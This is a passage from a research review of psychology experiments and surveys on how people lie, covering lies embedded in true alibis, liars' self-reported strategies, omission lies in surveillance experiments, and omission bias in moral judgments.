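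This could mean they deliberately adjusted the lie to fit, and some said they did. Asked openly about their strategies, the 72 students with mixed statements mentioned keeping the two parts consistent 19 times. Many more ticked "matching the amount of details" when shown a list of possible strategies. But Verigin's team acknowledges another explanation. Students who did one errand had just crossed the campus and had fresh impressions to reuse in the false story, while those who did neither may have had nothing comparable to draw on. Either way, the comparison between the two groups' lies needs repeating, because the researchers added it to their original plan.

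Verigin's next experiment came closer to a real alibi. In it, 111 students and staff members had to imagine they were suspects in a burglary committed between one and three in the afternoon. One group told the truth about the whole day, a second lied only about those two hours, and a third made up the entire day. Both groups of liars had to claim an activity that a truth teller had actually done, and Verigin made sure they had not recently done it themselves.

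| Group | Details about 1–3 p.m. | Details about the rest of the day | Whole statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True throughout | 21.2 | 35.2 | 56.5 |
| False only from 1 to 3 p.m. | 15.2 | 36.5 | 51.7 |
| False throughout | 14.2 | 27.1 | 41.4 |

This time, surrounding the lie with true statements did not make it more detailed. People who lied about only two hours gave 15.2 details about them, and people who lied about the whole day gave 14.2. The data were almost four times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one. False accounts of the two hours were less detailed than true ones (*d* of about 0.54), although Verigin describes the evidence for that difference as weak at best.

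Verigin concludes that content-based checklists may be robust against embedded lies. The true hours in an account do not make the false ones better, so this holds if the investigator knows which two hours to examine. Over the whole statement, however, partial liars scored 51.7, much closer to truth tellers (56.5) than to complete liars (41.4), because most of what they said was true. An investigator who scores the entire account without knowing when the crime happened will therefore find it hard to pick them out.

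Verigin's two experiments gave different results on whether liars include more detail when they tell the truth alongside the lie. Verigin suggests that matching two short, separate errands takes less mental effort than keeping a whole day consistent. She also says the first result may be a fluke that later studies will not repeat. A simpler explanation may be that the campus students had more useful memories to draw on, since they had just been somewhere very like the place they had to describe. The alibi liars had to claim someone else's activity and had only older memories to use, if they had any. If so, a lie's detail depends on having a suitable memory, and telling the truth around it adds little without one.

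Two other studies also disagree with each other. Palena, Caso and Vrij (2019) found that people who told the truth about one event and lied about another gave fewer details about the false event. Deeb, Vrij and colleagues expected the same result in *When and how are lies told?* (2020), but when they interviewed 126 people about four events, one of them false, they found similar amounts of detail for all four. In a separate survey, they told 100 people to invent an event without any truthful details. The participants admitted that they had used real details anyway.

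Deeb and colleagues also looked at where people put the false event. Only 15 percent of interviewees told it first, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. The rest spread it fairly evenly across the other three positions. In the survey, people who planned to leave the lie until last mostly said that they wanted to get used to the interview, or to put off lying because it made them uncomfortable. Some wanted to gain the interviewer's trust first. An earlier experiment on insurance claims, which Deeb and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern. Claimants listed eight items, some of them false, and on average the first false one came third. They said they started with things they could prove, such as an item with a receipt, in order to seem honest. Telling the truth first may therefore lower the risk of exposure, even when it has nothing to do with the lie.

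### Comparing one part of a statement with another

If the false hours of an alibi are less detailed than the true ones, an investigator could in principle compare the rest of the account with the true hours. Some North American police officers do something like this, called baselining. In one survey that Verigin cites, 71 percent of experienced U.S. intelligence interviewers said they looked for departures from a person's normal way of talking.

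Verigin tested the idea with 148 people, mostly students, who each read one alibi from the burglary experiment. Half of the alibis were entirely true, and half were false only between one and three o'clock. Verigin highlighted those two hours in every alibi and asked readers to judge whether that part was true. Half of the readers were also told that other evidence had confirmed the rest of the alibi, and were asked to compare it with the highlighted part.

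The comparison helped little, if at all. Readers who made it were right 55 percent of the time, against 51 percent for the others, and neither figure is far from guessing. Readers tended to judge passages false, including 66 percent of the false ones and 59 percent of the true ones. When they rated their judgments on a seven-point scale, those who had made the comparison did slightly better, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The comparison may still help a little, but an officer couldn't rely on it.

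One likely reason for the failure is that a person's afternoon differs from his morning even when he is telling the truth. Two hours in a lecture hall give him less to describe than an evening with friends. To avoid this problem, Verigin recommends asking a person about the same event twice in different ways, such as first in order and then backward. A study by Caso, Palena and others did find that comparing parts of an interview improved judgments, but its interviewees described short tasks that the researchers had set, which may have been easier to compare than ordinary days.

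Many liars worry that a false passage will stand out, and they may put mental effort into making it match the rest of the story. The result suggests they have less reason to worry, because readers cannot compare the parts successfully.

### The work of joining lies to truth

Deeb and colleagues write that embedded lies need fewer mental resources than outright ones, which is a common view. Caso and colleagues tested a similar idea with 78 students in Italy. Two days before the interview, the researchers emailed each student, asking them to prepare an account of a memorable, out-of-the-ordinary event from the past year. A third had to tell the truth about the day, a third had to lie about all of it, and the rest had to lie about only the morning or only the afternoon, as the researchers directed. The researchers told the students that anyone the interviewer believed would earn an extra point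 on a university exam, and that the others would have to write a statement explaining why they had failed. Everyone got the point, and nobody wrote the statement.

Afterward the students rated the experience from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Truth tellers | Lied about half the day | Lied about the whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the interview | 25 | 46 | 50 |
| Effort spent preparing | 42 | 70 | 54 |
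| Time spent preparing | 31 | 50 | 44 |
| How credible they thought they were | 87 | 73 | 66 |

The half-day liars found the interview about as difficult as the whole-day liars did, with a four-point gap that was not significant. They put more effort into preparing than either of the other groups. Caso and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a complete invention should take more imagination. Their explanation is that a partial liar has to keep the false half of the day consistent with the true half. Every person, object and time that links the two halves has to match.

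This goes against the idea that embedding a lie in the truth reduces the mental effort of lying. The students may also have had just as much to remember, because they had to keep track of where the truth stopped. But the researchers had told them which half to falsify. A liar who can choose would normally change only the incriminating parts, and would place the joins between truth and lie where they are easy to manage. Someone who moves a whole museum visit to another Saturday, as most of Leins's liars did in some form, has very few joins.

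The groups were also less distinct than their names suggest. The whole-day liars reported that only about 75 percent of what they said was false, and the half-day liars reported 48 percent. To mimic real-life lying, Caso and colleagues had let all the liars base their lies on an event of their own suggestion. So even the whole-day liars probably drew on real experience, and a comparison with people who invented everything might have given different results.

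To test whether the extra preparation helped the liars, the researchers counted complications, which are occurrences that make a story less simple, such as a delayed train or a stumble on a step. Truth tellers tend to mention more of them because liars prefer to keep their stories simple. The truth tellers averaged 8.3 complications, the half-day liars 6.5 and the whole-day liars 5.0. Only the difference between the truth tellers and the whole-day liars was statistically significant (*d* = 0.72).

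The averages are in the order one would expect if adding truth makes a story look more truthful, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. The gap between truth tellers and half-day liars was a *d* of 0.40, and a study with 26 people in each group has only about a 3 in 10 chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The researchers also counted common knowledge details, which are general statements anyone could make about such an event, and excuses for not being able to say more. Neither of these signs of lying distinguished the groups at all.

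None of these experiments asked people to describe one real day and give it a false date, which is the easiest lie of this kind to tell and perhaps the hardest to catch from wording alone. To test it, an experimenter would have to let liars pick any day they liked and have a record of what they did both on that day and on the false date. Verigin proposes a similar study, in which participants would wear a video camera for several days before the interview, but she notes that it would take a lot of time and money.

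## What suspects, offenders and self-described good liars say they do

To learn which lies people choose, researchers have questioned students who had just lied in a staged police interview, convicted offenders in prison, and members of the public who rated their own skill at lying. Staying close to the truth was among the most common answers in all three groups. But these liars were reporting what they meant to do, or remembered meaning to do, which may differ from what they did.

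### Students accused of theft

In *Guilty and innocent suspects' strategies during police interrogations*, Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2007) had 82 police trainees each question a different mock suspect and judge whether the suspect was lying. Half of the trainees had first taken a three-hour course on how to use evidence in an interview. The guilty suspects had stolen money from a briefcase in a store. The innocent ones had handled the same briefcase for a harmless reason, so the evidence against both groups looked alike. After the interviews, the suspects described what they had done to seem truthful.

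Hartwig's doctoral thesis, *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (2005), gives the figures for the same experiment. Before the interview, 60.5 percent of the guilty suspects had a strategy, compared with 37.5 percent of the innocent ones. With only about 40 people in each group, the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 44 percentage points. The guilty suspects named many strategies, such as giving a detailed story, keeping it consistent, or avoiding lies, and none dominated. The innocent suspects mostly said they would tell the truth as it had happened.

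In an earlier experiment by the same team, which Hartwig also describes, the liars' most common answer was "keep the story simple." Some liars in the next experiment wanted a detailed story. The two aims conflict, and liars in more recent surveys still disagree about them.

*Impression and Information Management* (Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues, 2010), a follow-up study, gives a fuller count of the answers. The researchers sent 96 students to a library. Half stole a wallet from a briefcase lying on a box of books. The other half moved the briefcase and looked in the box for a book that was not there. The researchers then told all the students that they were suspects in a theft and had to convince an interviewer of their innocence. This time 75 percent of the guilty students and 50 percent of the innocent ones said they had a strategy.

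| What the student said | Guilty (48) | Innocent (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid lying | 12 | 2 |
| Give an innocent reason for being in the library | 8 | 0 |
| Act calm and relaxed | 6 | 5 |
| Deny or avoid incriminating details | 4 | 1 |
| Tell the whole truth | 0 | 18 |
| Other strategies | 9 | 8 |
| No strategy, because an innocent person doesn't need one | 0 | 19 |
| No strategy, in order to sound spontaneous | 8 | 2 |
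| No strategy, because they didn't know what would happen | 5 | 8 |

For a liar, "avoid lying" means telling the truth wherever possible and lying only where necessary. The thieves' ratings of their own stories fit this, averaging 5.5 on a scale from 1 (totally deceptive) to 10 (totally truthful), against 9.9 for the innocent students. A thief could truthfully describe going to the library, seeing the box and touching the briefcase, and lie only about the wallet. In a student thesis, Persson (2023) also found that mock suspects often said they told mostly truthful stories with some lies, and adapted what they said to the evidence.

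Hartwig and colleagues think guilty suspects avoid lying mainly to reduce the risk of exposure, since every false statement might contradict something the interviewer knows. Avoiding lies should also leave suspects less to invent and remember. The experiment can't show whether it eases moral discomfort, because the researchers had told the thieves that the wallet belonged to the experiment and that the theft was not real. The thieves also faced no penalty, since every student received a movie ticket.

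Although the guilty students avoided lies, they rated the interview's mental demands at 4.67 out of 10, compared with 3.33 for the innocent students (*d* of about 0.53). That gap is about half the one among Masip's students, perhaps partly because these thieves could describe a real visit to a library instead of a made-up alibi.

The eight thieves who chose to have no strategy feared sounding rehearsed, so they did not plan what to say. This was arguably a strategy too, one that saves effort before the interview but may take more during it, because the liar has to make decisions while speaking.

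### Offenders in prison

Students who steal a wallet on instruction have little experience of lying to the police, so Strömwall and Willén (2011), in *Inside Criminal Minds*, interviewed 35 offenders in prison, who described in their own words how they lie. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 strategies and identified each person's main one. The offenders most often mentioned staying close to the truth, keeping eye contact and having no strategy. The most common main strategies were staying close to the truth, not giving away information and having no strategy.

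Like the students, the offenders preferred to stay close to the truth, even though they knew what real penalties were like. But they varied widely, and a sample of 35 is too small to rank 13 strategies with confidence. Prisoners also may not be typical of criminals who lie, since the most successful liars are less likely to be in prison.

"Not giving away information" can mean leaving something out of an account or refusing to talk at all. Some offenders preferred to tell the police nothing, and Strömwall and Willén took this as a sign that these offenders understood what an interviewer needs from a suspect. Openly refusing to answer serves some of the same purposes as deception, because a silent suspect has nothing to invent, remember or contradict. It isn't deception, though, since it doesn't try to make the officer believe anything false.

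Few suspects stay silent throughout. *Strategies used by suspects during a police interview* (Arnold, 2021) cites a 1992 British study in which 1.7 percent of suspects fully used their right to silence and just under a fifth refused to answer at least one question. In another study, 16 percent used the right, but about half of those still answered some questions, and some made damaging statements. These figures are old and cover both innocent and guilty suspects.

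Real suspects can also lie about how serious their offence was. Arnold points out that someone arrested for an assault may admit to causing injuries but deny that they were as serious as the police allege, in the hope of facing a lesser charge. If the denial is false, it is an embedded lie, meant to make the suspect appear less guilty rather than innocent. Studies built on staged thefts will miss this strategy because a mock thief either took the wallet or didn't.

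### People who think they lie well

*Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*, by Verigin and colleagues, surveyed 194 people, mostly Americans, about lying in daily life. Participants rated their ability to get away with lies from 1 to 10. The researchers called the 68 people who gave themselves 8 or more good liars and the 51 who gave themselves 3 or less poor liars. All participants then chose the strategies they used from a list of ten. The percentages who chose the most relevant options are below.

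| Strategy | Poor liars (51) | In between (75) | Good liars (68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embed the lie in a truthful story | 26 | 35 | 65 |
| Keep the statement clear and simple | 39 | 65 | 63 |
| Tell a plausible story | 33 | 48 | 63 |
| Report a previous experience | 20 | 31 | 32 |
| Avoid details or be vague | 55 | 47 | 31 |
| Make everything up | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Only 14 of the 194 people said they made everything up, but the question was about everyday lies, most of which are too short to need complete invention. That may also be why only 28 percent said they described a previous experience, a far smaller share than in Leins's experiments, where people had to lie about an event at length.

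Self-described good liars were more likely than everyone else to say they embedded lies in truthful information. Good liars and those who rated themselves between good and poor were equally likely to say they kept things simple, while poor liars were less likely to. Good liars were also more likely than poor liars to say they gave details nobody could check.

Some of these gaps may arise because good liars chose more options of every kind. The published counts work out at about 4.0 options for each good liar and 2.4 for each poor one. One way to allow for this is to ask what share of each group's choices went to a given strategy. For keeping it simple, the calculation is:

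Good liars: 43 / 269 ≈ 16 percent

Poor liars: 20 / 122 ≈ 16 percent

The gap in simplicity disappears when each strategy is counted as a share of all the strategies a group chose. A smaller gap remains for embedding, which makes up 16 percent of the good liars' choices and 11 percent of the poor liars'. Avoidance still differs sharply, at 8 percent for good liars and 23 percent for poor liars. This adjustment may be too harsh, because good liars might really use more strategies, but it makes the survey weak evidence that skilled liars favor simplicity.

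The poor liars' preference for avoidance is a little surprising, since leaving things out is one of the easiest ways to deceive. People who find lying hard may choose the method that takes the least effort. Or vague answers may make listeners suspicious, leading people who often give them to conclude that they lie badly. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A list of options and an open question

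Before they saw the list, participants in *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* described their strategies in their own words. Coders sorted the answers into seven categories, and the groups differed significantly only in having no strategy, which six poor liars and no good liars reported. The other differences were in the same direction as on the list, but weaker. Among good liars, 28 percent mentioned using truthful information and 34 percent mentioned leaving something out, compared with 14 percent and 49 percent of poor liars.

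The researchers suggest that people find it hard to put their reasons into words, and that coding free answers involves a good deal of judgment. Both explanations are reasonable, but a list can also suggest answers to people. Someone who reads "embedding the lie into an otherwise truthful story" may recognize a habit, or may only think it sounds like something a clever liar would do. Verigin's campus students showed a similar pattern when asked about matching details.

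A serious weakness is that nobody tested whether the self-described good liars were actually good at lying. People who rated themselves highly told more white lies and exaggerations, and the researchers note that getting away with trivial lies may have inflated their opinion of their ability. Confidence may also differ between men and women, since men made up 63 percent of the self-described good liars and women made up 70 percent of the self-described poor ones.

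Liars can also misjudge how convincing they were in a particular interview. In the staged theft with police trainees, about 42 percent of the guilty suspects who faced a trained interviewer thought they had been convincing, but the interviewers believed only 14 percent. The gap was smaller for guilty suspects who faced untrained trainees, as 60 percent thought they had been convincing and 45 percent were believed. In everyday life, a liar may never learn that a friend saw through a story but was too polite to say so. The survey is therefore best read as a description of what confident liars think works.

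### What a simple story saves and what it costs

According to Hartwig, a false story has to be detailed enough to sound like a real experience but simple enough to repeat later. This explains why some liars want detail and others want simplicity.

Besides taking effort to invent and remember, each false detail has to fit with all the others. Any two of the four invented facts in the bracelet thief's story about an afternoon at home could conflict, and four facts make six pairs:

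4 × 3 / 2 = 6

Suppose he adds a pizza, a phone call at three, a neighbor at the door and rain when his brother left. He now has eight facts and 28 pairs:

8 × 7 / 2 = 28

Most pairs of details in a story, such as a pizza and the rain, can't realistically contradict each other. But the number of possible contradictions grows faster than the number of details, so a liar who cuts a few details saves more checking than he might expect.

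The two favorite strategies of self-described good liars, keeping a story simple and drawing on real memories, are partly alternatives. The more of a story a liar takes from memory, the less he needs to keep it short, because remembered details already fit together. For example, someone who describes a real visit but gives a false date can include more detail, as long as he leaves out anything that might reveal the real date.

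A simple story may sound less like the truth. Hines, Colwell and colleagues (2010), in *Impression management strategies of deceivers and honest reporters in an investigative interview*, had 66 people take part in a small theft and gave them a week to prepare for an interview, in which 32 reported the theft honestly and 34 tried to avoid being found guilty. Both groups said that clear, careful stories without contradictions mattered more for convincing the interviewer than vivid and spontaneous ones. The liars attached more importance than the honest people to preparing, controlling information and keeping eye contact, and less to getting the minor details right.

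Hines and colleagues conclude that the strategies people described are unlikely to succeed against someone who analyzes the content of their statements. Arnold gives the example of mentioning few details to keep the story simple. Detailed accounts score better on checklists and are more convincing to ordinary listeners, so a short account makes the liar less likely to contradict himself but more likely to be doubted.

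Honest people in this experiment had much the same idea of how to be convincing, and it could hurt them too. A witness who leaves out the odd or confusing parts of a true story to sound clear could look more like a liar.

How much a liar risks by giving little detail depends on the occasion. A ten-minute account of why someone missed lunch would seem strange, while a suspect who gives two sentences about a whole afternoon invites more questions. The signs that separate liars from truth tellers are also weak. The survey of good liars cites a large meta-analysis in which sounding implausible was one of the strongest signs of lying, with a *d* of only 0.23. At that effect size, a randomly chosen truth teller would sound more plausible than a randomly chosen liar about 56% of the time.

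Liars may not always keep things simple. In a 2026 experiment, *Indicadores verbales de las mentiras por omisión*, liars who only had to leave something out showed no sign of simplifying.

### Simple or detailed stories in Japan

Most of this research comes from Europe and the United States. Tabata and Vrij (2023), in *The relationship between Japanese adults' age and self-reported verbal strategies when lying*, asked 153 people in Japan, aged 18 to 73, to write down how they make their lies convincing in daily life. Participants had five minutes and could list as many methods as they liked. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 strategies.

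The most common strategy was to deny or avoid incriminating details, with 56 mentions, followed by being clear and orderly, with 44. Giving minimal detail had 43 mentions and giving rich detail had almost as many, with 41. Tabata and Vrij suggest that the choice between them may depend on the situation or the liar's personality. People may also be thinking of different lies, since an invented holiday needs much more detail than a false excuse.

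Two of the strategies, making the story ambiguous and adding irrelevant details, had not come up when researchers asked people in Sweden and the United States open questions. Tabata and Vrij link them to a Japanese style of conversation that relies more on context and less on explicit words. But vagueness is not unique to Japan, since 43 percent of the mostly American people in the survey of good liars said they avoided details or were vague. *Differences between Japanese and British participants in self-reported verbal strategies* (Tabata and Vrij, 2022), an earlier comparison, found that British participants were more likely than Japanese ones to try to lie in a logical way and to focus on facts, which does suggest some cultural difference.

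Older people in the Japanese study reported fewer strategies (the correlation between age and the number reported was −0.40). The strategies they mentioned less often included giving rich detail, which takes effort to invent. Tabata and Vrij think declining mental abilities may lead people to choose simpler lies, but they did not measure those abilities, and they acknowledge that older people might have dropped methods that don't work. The method may also have contributed, because participants had five minutes to list as many strategies as possible, which favors quick recall and writing. Many of the younger participants had also just left a social psychology class, which may have given them more to say about lying.

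### Whether liars do what they say

A strategy makes lying easier only if the liar carries it out. To find out whether liars do, researchers have to compare the strategies liars report with what those liars said in the interview.

*Counter-Interrogation Strategies among Small Cells of Suspects* (2013) compared the strategies of liars and truth tellers among 126 people in groups of three. Half of the groups committed a mock crime, and the others did a harmless task. Interviewers then questioned each person alone. Afterward the truth tellers most often said their strategy had been to be honest, while the liars said theirs had been to give away little and be consistent. The truth tellers were also more forthcoming than the liars in the interviews.

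Consistency is harder for a group, because three liars interviewed separately have to match one another's answers without hearing them, while a single liar has to match only his own earlier answers. Saying little helps here too, since it leaves fewer points on which the three accounts can differ. But the experiment doesn't show whether each person's description of his own strategy is reliable. Liars as a group could be less forthcoming than truth tellers even if those who said they held back revealed no less than the other liars.

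In a student thesis, *Do Suspects Use the Counter-Interrogation Strategies They Say They Use?*, 299 people committed a mock crime and tried to convince an interviewer that they were innocent. The thesis compared their self-reports with the interview transcripts and identified 15 strategies, including staying close to the truth. The self-reports matched the transcripts for some strategies but not for others. One possible reason is that some strategies are easier to identify in a transcript. It is usually obvious whether someone had a cover story, but "providing detail" can mean many things, and people seem to have reported it less accurately.

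The evidence that liars keep their stories simple is hard to interpret because it relies on their own accounts of how much detail they gave. A liar who says he kept his story simple may mean that he used few words, told events in order, or left out anything complicated. He may also have talked for longer than he remembers.

Studies of real police interviews record what suspects do instead of relying on what they say they do. Arnold analyzed 146 interviews in England, mostly about common crimes, and found three styles: avoidant, antagonistic and compliant. A quarter of the cases didn't fit any one style or a mixture of two, so a suspect who names a single strategy may be describing only part of an interview. Arnold also describes a study of more than 100 interviews in Britain, Australia and the United States that separated suspects who simply denied the offense from those who gave reasons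 why they couldn't have done it. A bare denial is about the simplest story a guilty person can tell, and he can repeat it without risking a mistake in the details. But an innocent person with nothing to add might say the same thing, and in most real cases researchers can't be sure which suspects were lying.

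## Leaving something out: a surveillance experiment

To study omission lies, researchers in Portsmouth, England, had people watch a man walk through a town and then told some of them what to leave out when describing it. *Indicadores verbales de las mentiras por omisión*, by Aldert Vrij, Sharon Leal and colleagues, reports how 145 participants described the walk.

### Following the man with the bandana

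Each participant played a new government surveillance officer and had to follow a man with a blue bandana on his wrist for about 20 minutes without being noticed. He crossed a square, took money from a cash machine and went to a shopping center, where someone gave him a package. Then he walked to a park, took a phone call near a tunnel, handed the package to a second person and went back to the university. The researchers had scripted the whole sequence, including a pause to tie his shoelaces.

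Back in the laboratory, 42 participants heard that they should report everything, and the rest heard that the interviewer might be a double agent. Of the rest, 52 had to hide the meeting in the park, and 51 had to hide both meetings and the fact that the man had entered the shopping center. Both groups could tell the truth about everything else. Anyone the interviewer believed would enter a draw for prizes of up to £150, and anyone he doubted would have to write a report.

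The interviewer first asked for everything the participant had seen. He then asked for sketches, with a spoken commentary, of the visit to the cash machine and the phone call in the park, which came just before the meeting that all the liars were hiding. Finally, he played a recording of someone describing a motor race at length, as an example of the detail he wanted, and asked for the whole story again. He never asked whether the participant had met anybody.

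### Comparing only the true parts

Vrij's team excluded the park meeting and everything that happened in the shopping center from the main comparison, leaving only the parts that all three groups could describe truthfully, such as the cash machine, the streets and the phone call. Counting everything people said would mostly have shown that the liars had followed their instructions. Truth tellers, for instance, could describe both meetings, so they said more about them. Any difference that remained between the groups had to come from how people tell the truth while hiding something else.

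Coders who didn't know who was lying then counted several features of each interview.

| Average per person | Truth tellers | Hid the park meeting | Hid both meetings and the shopping center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of things seen, heard or otherwise sensed | 95.4 | 81.9 | 92.5 |
| Details of place and time | 66.4 | 59.3 | 67.1 |
| Complications | 6.8 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Common knowledge details | 0.74 | 2.17 | 2.67 |
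| How truthful they said they had been | 94% | 75% | 61% |

Only common knowledge details reliably separated truth tellers from liars. Liars who hid one meeting used more of them than truth tellers did (*d* = 1.12), as did liars who hid more (*d* = 1.30). The amount of detail did not differ reliably. Truth tellers mentioned more complications, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

One of the coders' examples of a common knowledge detail is "the man then walked in the direction of Victoria Park." Someone leaving out the shopping center would need a very similar sentence to get him from the cash machine to the park. So the extra common knowledge details may simply be what people say to cover a gap.

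The counts from different parts of the walk fit this idea fairly well. People who hid only the park meeting used an average of 1.36 common knowledge details about the rest of their time in the park and 0.82 about the streets. People who also hid the shopping center used about 1.3 in both places, and for them the streets led to and from something they could not mention. But covering a gap can't be the whole explanation. People who hid only the park meeting also seem to have been more general than truth tellers about the streets, where they had nothing to cover, although this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

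The liars could have followed their instructions without saying anything false, but they rated themselves 75 and 61 percent truthful. Vrij's team takes this to mean that people regard deliberate omission as lying, though philosophers disagree about whether it is. Some of the liars may have said something false to cover the gap, which would have lowered their ratings too.

### The missing preference for simplicity

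Vrij's team predicted that liars would report keeping their stories simple more than truth tellers did. On a scale from 1 to 7, truth tellers averaged 4.60, people who hid one meeting averaged 4.35, and people who hid more averaged 4.69. These differences are too small to be meaningful. Of the 61 liars who went into the interview with a strategy, 8 planned to keep it simple and 16 planned to be detailed.

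The team's figures don't support another explanation it suggests, that the liars were busy controlling how they looked and so paid less attention to what they said. All three groups gave almost the same rating for attention to demeanor, between 5.22 and 5.26. About a fifth of the liars (20 of 101) and of the truth tellers (9 of 41) mentioned body language when they later described what they had done.

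Across all 145 participants, those who said they had kept things simple did give fewer sensory details (a correlation of −0.33) and slightly more common knowledge details (0.17). The second correlation accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in common knowledge details, so omission liars are mostly unaware of what makes them speak in generalities or don't describe it as simplicity.

### The same cues in earlier experiments

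The same research group had already published five omission experiments. In *Verbal cues to deceit when lying through omitting information* (2020), 44 truth tellers and 41 liars answered questions about a conversation they had taken part in, and the liars had to avoid one aspect of it. In *Verbal Cues to Deceit when Lying through Omitting Information* (2023), Leal, Vrij and colleagues showed people a video of a secret meeting. Leal's group published two more experiments in 2023 and 2024. In *Mentiras por omisión* (2025), Vrij, Leal, Deeb and Fisher sent 152 people on almost the same surveillance mission. The liars hid one or both meetings but could mention the shopping center.

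The table shows how much truth tellers and liars differed, measured in *d*. For the last three experiments, the researchers separated the parts of the story right beside the omission from the parts further away. The 2026 figures are derived from the published averages, with the two groups of liars combined.

| Experiment | Extra complications from truth tellers | Extra common knowledge details from liars |
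|---|---|---|
| 2020, a conversation | 0.34 | not counted |
| 2023, a video | 0.68 | not counted |
| 2023, second experiment | 0.81 | not counted |
| 2024 | 0.43 beside the omission, 0.31 elsewhere | 1.04 beside, 0.27 elsewhere |
| 2025, surveillance | 0.72 beside, 0.99 elsewhere | 1.18 beside, 0.45 elsewhere |
| 2026, surveillance | 0.37 beside, 0.27 elsewhere | 0.97 beside, 0.75 elsewhere |

Truth tellers gave more complications in all six experiments, but some of the differences are small and could be due to chance. Liars gave more common knowledge details in all three experiments that counted them, and the difference was always larger in the parts of the account next to the omission. The amount of detail is a much less reliable sign of lying. In the video experiment, liars gave more details than truth tellers, which Leal and colleagues called an atypical result.

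The Portsmouth group ran all six experiments, so a replication by an unconnected laboratory would be more informative than a seventh from Portsmouth. The two surveillance experiments also disagree, although they used nearly the same walk. *Mentiras por omisión* found a large difference, with truth tellers averaging 10.0 complications and the two groups of liars 4.5 and 5.1. In the other experiment, a year later, the difference was much smaller.

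Vrij's team attributes the change to the larger omission. They say that once they had excluded everything about the shopping center, the shared part of the story was too short for differences to appear. The published counts don't fit this explanation very well, because the shared part of the truth tellers' accounts contained about 162 details in 2026 and only about 119 in 2025, though different coders may have counted differently.

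The larger omission wasn't especially large either. The team measures an omission by how much truth tellers say about the part that liars leave out. In the 2026 experiment, that was about 46 of the truth tellers' 208 details, or 22 percent. The team describes the omission in the 2024 experiment, at 20 percent, as perhaps the smallest anyone has tested. So the experiments provide little evidence about someone who hides most of an afternoon, and none about someone who hides five minutes of it.

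### What two extra phrases can tell an interviewer

If the counts of common knowledge details followed bell curves, a randomly chosen liar would use more of them than a randomly chosen truth teller about 80 percent of the time. But the difference is one or two phrases in an account with 140 to 160 details of other kinds.

The groups also overlap. The liars who hid one meeting averaged 2.17 common knowledge details, with a standard deviation of 1.57. A liar one standard deviation below that average would have used 0.6, fewer than the typical truth teller.

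With the best possible dividing line, a gap of this size would sort roughly 73 percent of people correctly if the bell curves held. Suppose an investigator applies it to 100 people, of whom 10 are leaving something out. He would catch about 7 of the 10 and wrongly suspect about 24 of the 90 who told everything. The share of his suspicions that were right would be:

7.3 / (7.3 + 24.3) ≈ 0.23

That is better than the 15 percent for Loconte and Kleinberg's language model on the same assumption, but more than three-quarters of the people he suspected would still be honest.

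An investigator would do worse in practice. The researchers had transcripts, and for each one they averaged the counts of two coders, who did not always agree on what was common knowledge. They also knew which parts of the walk to set aside. The average of 0.74 for truth tellers comes from this one walk and interview. Nobody knows how many such phrases an honest person would use about a trip to the dentist, so an investigator wouldn't know what count separates liars from truth tellers.

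He might get more use out of the phrases as prompts for questions. If a detailed account suddenly becomes general ("then he went to the park"), he can ask what happened on the way. He loses little by asking if the person has nothing to hide.

### What omission saves and what it still demands

A liar who leaves something out has nothing to invent and little to remember, as the bracelet thief's four answers showed. According to *Mentiras por omisión*, he also gives investigators no false leads to check, which lowers the risk of exposure. If someone finds out, he can say he forgot, an excuse that isn't available to a man who invented a visit from his brother.

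The liar still has to know exactly what to skip and avoid hinting at it, which is harder than it sounds. The man in the bandana received the package in the shopping center and gave it away in the park. A participant hiding both meetings could not say that the man was carrying a package as he walked to the park, since the interviewer would want to know where it came from. A participant hiding only the park meeting could mention the package, but not that the man came back without it. Either remark could reveal a meeting without describing it. The researchers call the parts of the story next to the omission "essential" because such slips are likely there.

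Participants in the surveillance experiment did not rate how hard the interview was, so the experiment does not show how much effort omission takes. They did rate how thoroughly they had prepared, and the liars' ratings (5.19 and 4.82 out of 7) were close to the truth tellers' (5.04). Caso's half-day liars, by contrast, put much more effort into preparing than the truth tellers did. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies asked different questions, but the difference is what one would expect if people who leave something out have no false story to join to the true one.

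The experiment also made omission easier than usual because the researchers told people exactly what to hide. The bracelet thief has to work out for himself that he can safely mention the coffee but perhaps not the street outside the jeweler's. If the police have camera footage of him in the shop, leaving out the visit may harm him more than admitting it.

### Silence and blame

Participants in the surveillance experiment were told that the interviewer might be a double agent, which gave them a good reason to deceive him. The experiment therefore can't show whether omission reduces moral discomfort. Research on how people judge others offers some indirect evidence. In experiments that Spranca, Minsk and Baron published in 1991, people judged harm caused by an action more severely than the same harm caused by doing nothing, a pattern psychologists call omission bias.

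In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the first of these experiments with 313 Americans. One of the two stories they used is about deceiving the police. Ellen sees a car accident and knows that Lyle, who lives in her town, caused it by failing to stop. The other driver, Peter, is a stranger. In one version Ellen tells the police that Peter failed to stop, and in the other she tells them nothing. In both versions, participants read that she doesn't want Lyle punished and knows that only her testimony would put the blame on him.

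In the 1991 experiment, people read all the versions side by side. Critics suspected that the comparison had produced the bias, so Jamison and colleagues showed each person only one version. Readers still rated Ellen's false statement as more immoral than her silence (*d* = 0.47) and awarded Peter more compensation for it (*d* = 0.40). They also thought she had meant to harm him more when she lied (*d* = 0.58), although her reasoning was the same in both versions. With a *d* of 0.47, a randomly chosen reader of the lie would judge Ellen more harshly than a randomly chosen reader of the silence about 63 percent of the time, so many people judged the silence about as harshly as the lie.

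A meta-analysis of 21 samples, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), found an average effect of almost the same size (*g* = 0.45). The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.14 to 0.77, and there were some signs that journals favored positive results. The bias was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions. It also extends beyond physical harm. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* reports that people judged cheating and theft less wrong, and less deserving of punishment, when they were committed by omission.

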